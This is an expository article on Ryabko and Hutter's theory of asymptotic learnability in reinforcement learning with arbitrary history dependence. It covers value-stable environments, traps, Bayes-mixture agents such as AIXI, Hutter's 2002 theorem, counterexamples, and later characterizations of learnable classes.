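# Ryabko and Hutter on learning in environments with arbitrary history dependence

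## The question before 2006: acting well in an unknown environment

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. After each action, an agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, and over many rounds it should learn to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the theory assumes that the world has a simple structure, for instance that its next state depends only on its present state and the latest action. In 2006 and 2008, the computer scientists Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter dropped that assumption. They asked in which unknown environments a single agent can learn to achieve the best possible long-run average reward when what happens next may depend on the entire history. Their answer was a condition called value-stability, which roughly requires that an agent that knows the environment can make up for past mistakes quickly enough. The question and most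 of the definitions came from a general theory of agents that Hutter had been developing since 2000.

### Agents, environments and the long run

In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) divide time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. There are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, and rewards range from 0 to some maximum. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history and the latest action. A policy, written p, is a rule that gives the next action from the whole history. The agent does not know the true environment, μ, but knows a class of environments that contains it.

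Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) gives an example in which rewards can depend on what the agent did thousands of steps earlier. Of the two actions, 0 and 1, only action 1 is ever rewarded, and only if the agent has earlier taken action 0 many times in a row. The number of rewarded steps grows faster than the length of that run. Ten steps of action 0 allow about a hundred rewarded steps, and a hundred allow about ten thousand.

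The standard models are more restrictive. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), states change in the same way, but the agent cannot see them and has to infer what it can from its observations.

Ryabko and Hutter measure success by average reward, the total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps grows without bound. This average may not converge. If rewards come in blocks of doubling length (a 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on), it keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. They therefore define success using the upper and lower limits of the average. When both equal the same constant with probability 1, that constant is the policy's limiting average value in the environment.

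An environment is explorable if some policy's average value there converges to a limit, V*, that no other policy's upper limiting average exceeds. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if it attains V* in every one of them. This is demanding because a single policy, fixed before the agent has seen anything, has to do as well in the long run as one chosen with knowledge of the environment.

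In another respect the standard is lenient, because finite losses do not affect the limiting average value. Hutter's 2000 report also describes a class in which exactly one action out of a large number N is correct and always gives a reward of 1, while all the others give 0. An agent can only try the actions in turn, and with a million of them it may go unrewarded for 999,999 steps, but its limiting average value is still 1. Under this definition, it does not matter how long learning takes, provided that the damage done along the way can be repaired.

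### Why no policy succeeds everywhere

Sometimes an agent cannot repair the damage from a mistake. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, going left on the first step fixes the reward at 1 forever, and going right fixes it at 0 forever. In the other, the sides are swapped. In both, nothing the agent does after the first step changes the reward.

Both environments are explorable with V* = 1, since an agent that knows which one it is in can go in the rewarded direction. But a single policy for both must choose its first action before observing anything. If it goes left, it earns nothing in the second environment, and if it goes right, it earns nothing in the first. Tossing a coin does not help, because the agent then ends up with 0 with probability 1/2 in each environment, and the definition requires success with probability 1. Hutter gave this example in 2000, and in *Universal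 Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) he called it "HeavenHell" and concluded that "No single agent can perform well in both environments".

The obstacle in this example is the trap, a situation from which the agent can no longer attain the best long-run reward. Long memory, randomness and the number of candidates are not to blame, since the class has only two members, both deterministic MDPs with a handful of states. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, trace the difficulty of active learning to traps, at least for countable classes (those whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on). An agent that starts out ignorant will take some wrong actions, so the best long-run reward must still be attainable after them.

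In a 2000 report, Hutter considers a softer standard than self-optimization, one that would count the fatal first step as a single wrong decision rather than a lifetime of lost reward, because the agent had too little information to decide correctly.

### Classes that were learnable by 2005

The best-studied environments in which an agent can recover from mistakes are ergodic MDPs. An MDP is ergodic if there is a policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The two trap environments are not ergodic, since no sequence of actions leads out of the bad state. In an ergodic MDP every state stays within reach, so the agent can experiment without getting trapped.

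In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter sketched a crude but adequate method. In a run of m steps, the agent acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities from what it sees, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. In a run of a million steps, it acts at random for about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the time. The error in the estimates shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples, so it is also of the order of 1%. As m grows, the share of random steps and the estimation error both fall like m^(-1/3), so the average reward approaches the best possible one.

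POMDPs are harder because the agent can neither see its state nor reset the environment, so it can't simply start two policies from the same situation to compare them fairly. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (2005), Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour found a substitute for resetting. They assumed a finite POMDP that is connected, meaning that for any two states, some strategy has a positive probability of getting from the first to the second. If the agent takes a random walk with occasional pauses in such a POMDP, the probabilities of its being in the various states approach one fixed distribution, wherever it started. Each repetition of a long enough walk at least halves the remaining discrepancy, so ten repetitions reduce it to at most about a thousandth of its original size.

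Their algorithm works in phases. In phase t it tries every strategy that uses only the last t observations, for t steps at a time, with a walk of this kind between trials. Then, for a long stretch, it runs the strategy that did best in the trials, still with walks in between. The walks never stop, but the share of time they take falls roughly like (log t)/t, so the average reward converges with probability 1 to the best attainable. The number of strategies to test grows doubly exponentially in t, so this version is more a proof that such learning is possible than a practical procedure. The paper also gives a faster version. Even-Dar and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee of this kind for general POMDPs, even in the limit. Ryabko and Hutter described finite connected POMDPs as "apparently the largest class of environments considered" up to then.

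Sequence prediction is much easier because its environments are passive, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect what it observes. Hutter's 2003 paper *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* illustrated this with weather forecasts. Taking an umbrella or sunglasses changes how pleasant the day is, but not tomorrow's weather, so a wrong guess reduces the reward only in that round. The agent also finds out what the other choice would have earned, which an agent in a reactive environment usually does not.

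For passive environments, Hutter assumed only that the true environment belongs to a countable class. His predictor starts by giving each environment in the class a positive prior weight. If an informed predictor, which uses the true probabilities, makes an expected E errors, Hutter's makes at most 2S + 2√(E·S) more in expectation, where S is no larger than the natural logarithm of one over the true environment's weight. For example, if the weight is 0.01 and the informed predictor makes an expected 10,000 errors in 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 440 extra errors, which raises the expected error rate from 10% to at most 10.4%. The gap between the two rates closes over longer runs.

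### Bayes mixtures and AIXI

The predictor's method can at least be defined for agents whose actions do matter. The agent starts with a countable class of environments and gives each a positive prior weight, with the weights summing to 1. The Bayes mixture, written ξ, is the weighted average of these environments. It is formally an environment itself, since it assigns a probability to every next observation and reward. As the history grows, weight shifts toward the environments that predicted it well. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward under ξ.

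AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, results from taking the class to be all computable environments and giving more weight to simpler ones. The weight of an environment ν is proportional to 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI is uncomputable and serves as a theoretical model of a very general agent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the name more broadly for the optimal policy in a Bayes mixture over any countable class.

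Such an agent can fail even where success is possible. If it faces the two trap environments with prior weights 0.6 and 0.4, it goes the way that yields reward in the more likely one. If the other is the true environment, it never gets any reward. Traps of this kind are not the only problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its prior is badly chosen.

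### Hutter's 2002 theorem

Hutter proved a conditional result. In 2002 he defined value as the expected average reward over the first m steps, with the horizon m fixed in advance, rather than as the limiting average defined above. Each m has its own Bayes-optimal policy. In this version, a sequence of policies, one for each m, is "self-optimizing" if its expected average reward approaches the best attainable in every environment of the class as m grows.

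The theorem is that if some sequence of policies is self-optimizing for a class in this sense, then the sequence of Bayes-optimal policies is too. The designer of the Bayesian agent does not need to know what the first sequence is or where it came from.

The proof is short. Fix m, and call the gap between the best expected average reward in an environment and the one a given policy earns there the policy's shortfall. It is never negative. Average a policy's shortfalls over the class, using the prior weights. Because the expected reward under ξ is just the weighted average of the expected rewards in the separate environments, the policy that maximizes reward under ξ is also the one that minimizes this weighted shortfall. So the Bayes-optimal policy's weighted shortfall is no larger than the rival's. It is a sum of non-negative terms, one per environment, and no single term can exceed the whole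 sum. The term for ν is the prior weight of ν times the shortfall in ν. Dividing by the weight gives

shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy in ν ≤ (weighted shortfall of the rival) / (prior weight of ν).

If ν has weight 0.1 and the rival's weighted shortfall is 0.001, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short in ν by at most 0.01 per step.

It remains to show that the rival's weighted shortfall goes to zero. This is immediate for a finite class, but in an infinite one the rival may converge more and more slowly further down the list. Hutter handles this case using the fact that rewards are bounded, say between 0 and 1. Some finite set of environments carries at least 0.999 of the weight, and the rest can add at most 0.001, however badly the rival does in them. In each environment in the finite set, the rival's shortfall eventually drops below 0.001, so from some m onwards the total is below 0.002.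 The same argument works for any other small number. The prior weight of the true environment is a fixed positive number, so the limit is still zero after dividing by it.

But a small weight can make the guarantee very weak at any realistic m. Under AIXI-style weights, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^(-30). An average shortfall can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the rival's weighted shortfall is below 10^(-30).

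For the two trap environments with equal weights, every policy has a weighted shortfall of 0.5, so the bound is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is no constraint. The theorem is useful for ergodic MDPs, where comparison with the crude method of random exploration shows that the Bayes-optimal policies are self-optimizing for every countable class of such MDPs.

Hutter called the theorem's dependence on m its "unattractive point". The dependence matters because good policies for each separate m do not automatically give one good policy for the long run. In the environment where idle steps earn rewarded ones later, the best plan for a run of 110 steps is to wait for about 10 and collect for about 100, while for 10,100 steps it is to wait for about 100. The wait keeps growing with m, so an agent that tried to plan for an infinite m would wait forever and collect nothing. Yet one policy that ignores m can do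 perfectly well there, by waiting and collecting in rounds that get steadily longer, so that the idle share of its time shrinks to zero.

Hutter also proved a version without m, in which later rewards count for less and a single policy is compared with the best attainable from the history it is already in. Kim and Lee restate this version. Its standard is different because an agent that has already fallen into a trap meets it, since no agent could do better from there. Both versions concern expected reward. Hutter left for later work the question of whether the reward an agent actually collects also converges.

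The larger gap is that the theorem assumes a self-optimizing policy exists for the class, which has to be proved first. No such policy exists for the class of all computable environments, because it contains both trap environments, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI over that class. For narrower classes, researchers had found self-optimizing policies case by case, relying on states that an agent could revisit or on observations that its actions could not affect. An agent only needs to recover the reward, not to revisit states, and it may be unable to revisit them, because an environment that depends on the whole history may never be in the same state twice. Which classes of such environments admit a self-optimizing policy was still an open question.

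## 2006: value-stable environments and a policy that learns them

Ryabko and Hutter found a condition, value-stability, that is defined in terms of rewards rather than states. It limits how much an agent can still lose after a stretch of mistakes, once it knows which environment it is in. Any countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy.

The first version was Ryabko and Hutter's *Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), a 15-page paper for a seminar held early that year at Dagstuhl in Germany. A report followed in March, and in October they published the work at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference in Barcelona. The journal version appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science* in October 2008, with the same main theorem and proof and some further results under weaker conditions.

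### Catching up after k bad steps

Ryabko and Hutter explain value-stability with two people, A and B, in the same environment. B acts optimally from the start. A takes k actions, possibly all bad, and then learns what the true environment is and how to act in it. The environment is value-stable if, over the next n steps, A can earn as much as B except for a loss that is small relative to k.

The comparison leaves out whatever A lost during the first k steps. A never has to earn that back, because a fixed loss disappears from the long-run average. A only has to return quickly to earning at B's rate.

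Formally, an explorable environment ν is value-stable if there are reference rewards r_1, r_2, …, a recovery loss d(k,ε) and a failure probability φ(n,ε) such that, after every possible history before step k, A has a policy for which

P( (r_k + … + r_(k+n)) − (A's total reward in steps k to k+n) > d(k,ε) + nε ) ≤ φ(n,ε)

for every n and every ε > 0. The probability is conditional on the history. For each fixed ε, d(k,ε) must be o(k) and the values of φ(n,ε) must have a finite sum over n.

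The reference rewards stand for B. They are fixed numbers between 0 and the maximum reward, and their average must converge to V*. One can think of them as the rewards B expects at each step.

The recovery loss d(k,ε) is the reward A may still lose because of past mistakes after it has learned the truth. This loss must be o(k), meaning that it becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. A loss of √k qualifies, since it is 100 after 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 after a million (0.1%), but a loss of k/2 is always 50% and does not. The recovery loss also does not depend on n, so the total reward lost to A's mistakes is limited however long the comparison goes on.

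The term nε allows for bad luck, which even a perfectly informed agent can have. A may therefore fall behind by a further ε per step, where ε can be as small as one likes. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, A may be up to 10,100 behind after a million steps, or about 0.01 per step.

A may still do worse than this, but only with probability at most φ(n,ε). These probabilities must have a finite sum over n, which they do if they shrink like 1/n² but not if they shrink like 1/n. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, A exceeds the permitted loss only finitely often. The bound φ is the same for all histories, so a bad past does not weaken the guarantee that A can recover.

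The two trap environments fail this test. After a wrong first step, B earns 1 at every step and A earns 0, so A is n behind after n steps. For any ε below 1, the gap eventually exceeds d(k,ε) + nε, whatever d is.

Value-stability is defined in terms of an agent that knows the environment ν and whose policy may depend on every detail of it. The definition doesn't cover how an agent could find out that ν is the true environment. It also applies to one environment at a time, so the members of a class can be checked separately. Ryabko and Hutter note that this is typically much easier than proving directly that the class has a self-optimizing policy.

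### A working hypothesis and a rival

Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a policy that is self-optimizing for the class. Their proof constructs this policy, whereas Hutter's 2002 theorem assumed that such a policy existed.

The policy has to deal with the fact that an agent often learns only about the actions it takes, a problem that the *Editors' Introduction* to the conference (Balcázar, Long and Stephan, 2006) describes as typical of reinforcement learning. An agent that earns 0.8 per step may be in an environment where different behaviour would earn 1, and it may never find out unless it tries other actions. But it cannot try everything for long without lowering its average reward.

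Ryabko (2011) describes the construction informally in *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference*, starting with deterministic environments. The agent has a list of the environments in the class. It adopts the first one as its working hypothesis, ν^t, and acts optimally for ν^t until its average reward is within some small ε of the V* of ν^t. Then it looks down the list for another environment, ν^e, with a higher V*, and acts optimally for ν^e.

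If the reward does not come close to the value expected under ν^e, then ν^e is not the true environment, and the agent moves on to another rival. If it does come close, the agent returns to ν^t, gets closer to its V* than before, and tries ν^e again with a smaller tolerance. This cannot go on forever if ν^t is true, because no policy can keep earning more than the best possible average. Eventually the history contradicts either ν^t or ν^e. When it contradicts ν^t, the agent adopts the next environment on the list that is still consistent with the history.

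The agent only tries rivals with a higher V* than the working hypothesis ν^t. This is enough whether the V* of ν^t is higher than, lower than or equal to that of the true environment μ. If it is higher, the agent will fail to get the expected reward and will drop ν^t. If it is lower, the agent will at some point try μ as the rival, and those trials will show that ν^t is wrong. If the two values are equal, either the agent earns that value, in which case a wrong hypothesis does no harm, or it keeps falling short and drops ν^t.

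### Deciding when to drop an environment

In a random environment, one disappointing trial proves nothing. The agent therefore needs a statistical version of "inconsistent with the history", and for this it uses the Bayes mixture ξ. For each environment ν, it computes the ratio

ν(history) / ξ(history),

where ν(history) is the probability of the observations and rewards so far under ν, given the agent's actions, and ξ(history) is the same probability under the mixture. An environment stays under consideration as long as its ratio is at least 2^(-s), where s is a counter that starts at 1.

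Suppose a class contains two environments with equal prior weights. Whatever the agent does, one gives a reward half of the time and the other 90% of the time. If 10 of the first 20 steps brought a reward, the ratio for the 90% environment is about 0.00007, so the agent drops that environment at any threshold of 2^(-13) or higher. The ratio for the other environment is close to 2, the highest value possible with a prior weight of 1/2.

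The true environment can also fail the test by chance, especially early on, when the threshold is high. The agent recomputes the ratios at every step, and it raises s by one whenever it drops its working hypothesis or has no environments left. This halves the threshold, and environments excluded earlier may come back. By a standard inequality, the probability that the true environment's ratio ever falls below 2^(-s) is at most 2^(-s), which is less than 0.1% for s = 10. With probability 1, the ratio always stays above some positive number, so the true environment always passes once the threshold is low enough.

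The proof must then show that the agent can't test the same ν^e against the same ν^t forever. Suppose it did. If ν^e were the true environment, an informed agent could recover, so by value-stability and the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many trials would fail. If ν^t were the true environment, only finitely many could succeed, because each success pushes the average reward well above the V* of ν^t. An endless series of trials must contain infinitely many failures or infinitely many successes, so one of the two environments gives probability 0 to what the agent sees in the long run. That environment's ratio then goes to zero, and the agent drops it.

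Ryabko and Hutter use a list in which every environment appears infinitely often, so that the true environment is always considered again. For example, the list could contain the first environment, then the first two, then the first three, and so on.

The prior weights play a much smaller role here than in a Bayes-optimal agent, which chooses actions to maximize expected reward under ξ. This agent uses ξ only to judge whether an environment still fits the history.

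### Why trials have to be cheap

Even after the agent has settled on the true environment, it may keep testing other candidates forever, since infinitely many of them may offer more reward. Its average reward can converge to V* only if the reward lost to these tests is a vanishing share of the total, which is why d(k,ε) must be o(k).

A trial that begins at step k ends once the agent's reward lags behind the rival's reference rewards by more than d(k,ε) plus a small allowance per step. If the rival is the true environment, the agent has spent up to k steps acting on a wrong hypothesis, and even with the right policy it may lose as much as d(k,ε) before it recovers. Ending the trial sooner could therefore make the agent reject the true environment.

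So the length of a trial depends on d. Suppose the agent has taken k = 10,000 steps, the expected reward under the rival is 1 per step, the agent actually receives 0.5, and the allowance is 0.01. The lag beyond the allowance then grows by 0.49 per step. The trial ends after about 205 steps if d = 100, but takes about 10,205 steps if d = 5,000, which is more than the agent had taken before the trial began.

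If the agent had been earning 0.8 per step before the trial, its average falls to about 0.794 in the first case and to about 0.65 in the second. When d grows like √k, each later trial lowers the average by less. After a million steps, d is 1,000 and the same trial takes about 2,041 steps, or 0.2% of the total. If d were always k/2, each new trial would take about as many steps as everything before it, and would bring the average back down to about 0.65 no matter how many steps the agent had already taken.

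Before starting a trial, the agent follows the working hypothesis until k is so large that the recovery losses for both ν^t and ν^e are a tiny fraction of k. The recovery loss for ν^t matters because the agent has to return to ν^t after a trial in which it acted as if it were in a different environment. Each new trial of the same rival has a longer minimum length, and the agent also waits until that length is negligible relative to k.

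If rewards during a trial match the rival environment's higher rate, the trial ends by step 3k. By then, the agent has spent two thirds of its steps earning at that rate, which raises its overall average above the V* of ν^t and provides evidence against ν^t. The agent tightens its tolerances over time. Once it has settled on the true environment, its average reward, including rewards from trials, stays within a margin of V* that shrinks to zero.

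### Which environments are value-stable

Passive environments are the easiest case, because the agent's actions do not reduce the rewards it can earn later. In deterministic sequence prediction, for example, an agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. An informed agent can start predicting correctly at any time, so the reference rewards are all 1, the failure probability is 0, and d need not exceed 1.

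Every ergodic MDP with finitely many states is also value-stable. In Ryabko's proof, an agent in the wrong state first goes to a state that the optimal policy visits, then follows that policy. The expected travel time is finite and does not depend on how long the agent has acted suboptimally, so d can be zero. The allowance nε covers a trip of about 50 steps once n is large enough, for instance when n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. Long delays are so unlikely that their probabilities have a finite sum.

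A more general result uses mixing, which means that the distant past and the future become nearly independent. Let B be any event that concerns a process up to some time, and C any event that concerns it from k steps later onwards. If B and C were independent, the probability of both would be the product of their separate probabilities. The mixing coefficient α(k) is the largest possible difference between these two quantities. Ryabko and Hutter show that an explorable environment is value-stable if, after every history, some policy has expected total rewards that lag the reference rewards by at most d(k) = o(k), and its rewards mix at a rate slightly faster than 1/k. A coefficient of k^(-1.5), which is 0.001 for events 100 steps apart, is fast enough. The condition on expected rewards limits how much reward past mistakes can lose, and mixing makes large random deviations rare enough. Ryabko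 and Hutter meant the result to illustrate the connection between mixing and value-stability, and did not look for the slowest sufficient rate.

This covers some finite POMDPs. Their hidden states must be ergodic, as in an ergodic MDP, and every reward that ever occurs must have a positive probability in every state and after every action, as it might if rewards were noisy. Mixing is then exponentially fast, and d can be a constant. Learning methods already existed for finite ergodic MDPs and POMDPs, including the one by Even-Dar and colleagues, so these examples mainly show that value-stability is a weaker requirement than those of the older models.

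Ryabko and Hutter also built an example environment that is not a finite POMDP. It has an infinite row of slot-machine arms, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each arm, when pulled, gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise gives nothing. The agent starts at arm 0 and has three actions: it can pull the current arm, or it can move up one arm or straight back to arm 0 for no reward.

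There may be no best arm. For example, if arm i gives a reward with probability i/(i+1), the probabilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and V* is 1 although no arm always gives a reward. An optimal agent has to keep moving to higher arms forever, staying at each one long enough that the unrewarded moves become a negligible share of its time. It can move slowly enough that it is never beyond arm √k at step k.

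That makes recovery quick. After 10,000 steps, B is at arm 100 or lower. Wherever A is, it can return to the start with one action and then reach B's arm in at most 100 moves, so d is about √k. This argument depends on the action that returns to the start. Changing how far that action takes the agent can make d grow almost as fast as k.

The rows whose probabilities a computer program can list form a countable class, because there are only countably many programs. By the theorem, one policy therefore attains V* in all of them without knowing the probabilities in advance.

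### No learning rate and no practical algorithm

The proof shows that the agent makes each kind of mistake only finitely many times, but gives no bound on how many. For some classes no useful bound is possible. Suppose each environment gives zero reward until the agent enters a secret code of zeros and ones, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. There is one environment for each finite code, so the class is countable. Every environment in it is value-stable, with a constant d, because an agent that knows the code only has to enter it. But an agent that doesn't know the code can complete at most one new 20-digit sequence per step, and there are 1,048,576 of these. For any deterministic policy, there is therefore some 20-digit code that the agent takes more than a million steps to enter, and each additional digit roughly doubles the wait.

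The policy is also not a practical algorithm. Running it requires knowing V*, the reference rewards, d, φ and the recovery policies for every environment in the class, all of which the proof takes as given. V* alone depends on all policies over an infinite future, so in general no finite simulation can determine it. The agent also has to compute ξ, a sum over a class that may be infinite.

Ryabko later described the results as "first steps" towards solving the problem in full generality. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter counted this work among the "ad-hoc approaches" that were unlikely to compete with the Bayesian agent AIXI.

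## 2006 to 2008: how far the conditions can be weakened

The theorem for value-stable environments assumes that the recovery loss d(k,ε) is o(k), that the bound φ on the failure probability is the same for all histories, and that the class of environments is countable. Ryabko and Hutter gave counterexamples showing that dropping any one of these assumptions makes the theorem false. They also found learnable classes whose members are not value-stable. In 2008 they added weaker guarantees for environments in which recovery is slow or impossible.

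### Why the recovery loss must be o(k)

The counterexample uses two actions, a and b, and no observations apart from the reward. In the environment ν_0, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0, so the best policy is to always take a, and V* is 1.

There is also an environment ν_s for each s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In ν_s, a again always gives reward 1. Action b gives reward 2 if the agent has taken a at least s times and its longest run of b's is longer than the total number of a's so far. Otherwise b gives 0. An agent that knows it is in ν_5 can take a five times and then b forever. The first five b's give 0 and every later one gives 2, so V* is 2.

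An agent in ν_s can always recover from its mistakes, but it loses a lot of reward in doing so. After 1,000 steps of a, it must take b 1,000 times without reward before b starts to yield any, and in that time an always-optimal agent earns about 2,000. After a million steps of a, the loss is about two million. The recovery loss is thus proportional to k.

No single policy attains V* in ν_0 and in every ν_s. Suppose a policy attains it in every ν_s. Until b first gives reward 2, the agent sees exactly what it would see in ν_0, so it acts the same way in both. In ν_s it must eventually receive reward 2 for b, because otherwise its average reward could not exceed 1. By then, it has taken a at least s times, and its longest run of b's is longer than its number of a's.

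In ν_0, the same actions give an average below 1/2, since more than half of them are b's. For example, 100 a's and 101 b's give an average of 100/201. This happens for every s, and a larger s requires more a's, so the policy's average falls below 1/2 at arbitrarily late steps, although an agent that always took a would get 1.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Without ν_0, the class is learnable. The agent can take a once and b twice, then a once and b three times, and so on, so that each run of b's is one longer than the total number of a's so far. As soon as b gives a reward of 2, the agent takes b forever. In ν_100 this happens at step 5,250, and the average reward then rises towards 2.

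None of these environments is value-stable, yet one policy attains V* in all of them. Value-stability requires quick recovery from every history, including a million steps of action a, but an agent chooses its own actions and can avoid such histories. It can't avoid them if the environment might also be ν_0, where it should take a nearly all the time.

In their March 2006 report, Ryabko and Hutter wrote that value-stability was "in a certain sense necessary", meaning only that the theorem fails if the recovery loss may be proportional to k. In the 2008 version, they dropped that statement and said that value-stability is, strictly speaking, not necessary, even for countable classes. They proved this with the class of all ν_s except ν_0.

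No condition on individual environments could be both necessary and sufficient. A single explorable environment always forms a learnable class, because its optimal policy is self-optimizing for it. A necessary condition would therefore have to hold for every explorable environment, including both trap environments. It could not also be sufficient, because no policy succeeds in both of those. The environment ν_0 is value-stable, but adding it to a learnable class makes the class unlearnable. A necessary and sufficient condition would have to depend on the class as a whole.

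### Why the failure probability must not depend on the history

If φ could depend on the history, as long as its values still had a finite sum over n, one could set d to zero and treat the whole loss during recovery as a chance event. After 1,000 steps of a in ν_1, the agent falls about 2,000 behind. With ε = 0.1, the allowance nε covers this loss once n reaches 20,000, so φ could be 1 for the first 20,000 steps and 0 afterwards. After a million steps of a, φ could be 1 for 20 million steps, and its sum would still be finite. Every ν_s would meet this weaker condition, as would ν_0, although no policy is self-optimizing for all of them together.

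The requirement may be stricter than necessary, since it covers both the agent's past actions and its past observations. Ryabko and Hutter noted that every countable class of passive environments is learnable, which suggests that φ may not need to be uniform over observations, but they left the question open.

### Countable and uncountable classes

The counterexample for countability comes from deterministic sequence prediction, where every environment is value-stable. For any policy, there is a binary sequence that has a 1 wherever the policy predicts 0 and a 0 wherever it predicts 1. The policy is wrong at every step on that sequence and earns nothing, while V* is 1. So no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all binary sequences, which is uncountable.

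The sequences that a computer program can generate form a countable class, so the theorem applies to them. But no computable policy can learn them all, because anyone with a program for the policy could use it to write a program that generates a sequence the policy fails to learn.

Some uncountable classes are still learnable, such as the class of finite ergodic MDPs, whose transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. In 2008 Ryabko and Hutter called the question of when a learnable class need not be countable "perhaps the main open problem".

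Ryabko (2009) later made progress on this for passive environments, where the task is to predict probabilities. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* shows that if any predictor works for a class, however large, then so does some Bayes mixture of countably many of its members. For example, coins with every possible bias form an uncountable class, but a mixture of coins with rational biases is enough to predict them, because rational biases can be arbitrarily close to the true one.

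The result holds for two standards of prediction. The stricter one, total variation, requires the predicted probabilities of all future events, however distant, to converge to the true ones. A predictor can meet this standard if and only if the class is separable, meaning that some countable subset has members arbitrarily close to every member of the class. A necessary and sufficient condition like this is missing for reactive environments. But total variation is so strict that no predictor can meet it even for the class of all coins.

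The more lenient standard concerns only the next observation and averages the error over time. Under this standard, separability is sufficient but not necessary. Ryabko's counterexample is the class of sequences in which fewer than √n of the first n digits are 0s. No countable subset comes close to all of them, but a predictor can succeed by giving 0 a probability of about 1/n at step n. The first 10,000 digits contain fewer than 100 zeros, and the predictor's loss on each is at most about 13.3 bits, the logarithm of one over the probability it gave. Its average loss over all 10,000 digits is then below 0.14 bits per digit, and the bound goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

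*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) extends this work to classes of processes for which no predictor's error goes to zero. For any class and any predictor, some mixture of countably many members of the class does almost as well as that predictor on every process in the class. Its expected total loss over n steps is higher by at most about 8 log n, or roughly 160 bits after a million steps. Characterizing the classes for which the average loss goes to zero is still an open problem.

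Ryabko saw "no reason to suppose" that these results extend directly to active learning. Unlike a predictor, an agent can fall into a trap and has to decide what to explore. In 2009 Ryabko had asked whether a Bayesian agent with a prior on countably many environments is optimal throughout a class whenever some agent is. By Hutter's 2002 theorem, the answer is yes for countable classes, in the theorem's horizon-dependent sense, but the question remained open for larger ones.

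### Later work on learnable classes

Researchers have since found exact conditions for narrower problems. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among arms whose payoffs do not depend on its earlier choices, so there are no traps. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability when payoffs are random with arbitrary noise. Roughly, for every tolerance α, a single probability distribution over arms must have at least a fixed positive chance of drawing an arm within α of the best, whichever problem in the class the agent faces. With K arms, a uniform draw meets this condition because its chance is at least 1/K. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) gives a similar condition for payoffs that an adversary fixes in advance.

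*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) uses a framework that includes bandits and some forms of reinforcement learning. But the agent faces the same model afresh in every round, so a mistake in one round does not affect the next.

Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, kept an ongoing environment but assumed more about its structure. Their agent has a finite list of ways to summarize its history as a state, and at least one of them turns the environment into an MDP in which every relevant state remains reachable. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so the class of possible environments is uncountable, whereas Ryabko and Hutter's agent chooses from a countable list of fully specified environments. The stronger assumption allows a bound on how fast the agent learns. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting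 the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) states that the original algorithm's loss is of order √J·T^(2/3) for J summaries and T steps. With four summaries and a million steps, that is about 20,000, or 2% of the number of steps, up to a constant factor.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, considered value-stability "restrictive" and limited the size of the environment class instead. They used a discounted standard that an agent can meet even after falling into a trap. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a necessary and sufficient condition for average reward in environments with arbitrary history dependence.

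### Slow recovery and a weaker goal

In the 2008 version, Ryabko and Hutter also asked what an agent can achieve if recovery is always possible but may be slow. They call an environment recoverable if, after any history, some policy still attains the best possible upper limit of the average reward with probability 1, however long this takes.

For any countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy attains the best possible upper limit of average reward in every environment in the class. Its average reward comes arbitrarily close to that limit infinitely often, but may be much lower in between. Ryabko and Hutter call such a policy upper self-optimizing.

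The policy is much simpler than the one for value-stable environments, although it uses the same kind of list and the same ratio test. For each environment ν on the list, the agent acts optimally for ν until its average reward is within a small tolerance of the best upper limit for ν, or until ν fails the test. It then lowers the tolerance and the test's threshold and moves on to the next environment. One of these must happen, because ν eventually fails the test if the agent never gets the reward expected under it. The true environment comes up infinitely often, and once the threshold is low enough, each of its turns ends with the average reward within the tolerance. The agent does not need to keep its trials short, because only the high points of its average reward matter.

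This policy works for the class that contains ν_0 and every ν_s, since all of them are recoverable. Suppose the true environment is ν_0 and the agent has taken 100 a's and 101 b's. To raise its average reward to 0.99, it has to take 9,899 more a's. To test a further ν_s, it must then take at least 10,000 b's in a row, which brings the average back below 1/2. The average rises and falls this way forever, with an upper limit of 1.

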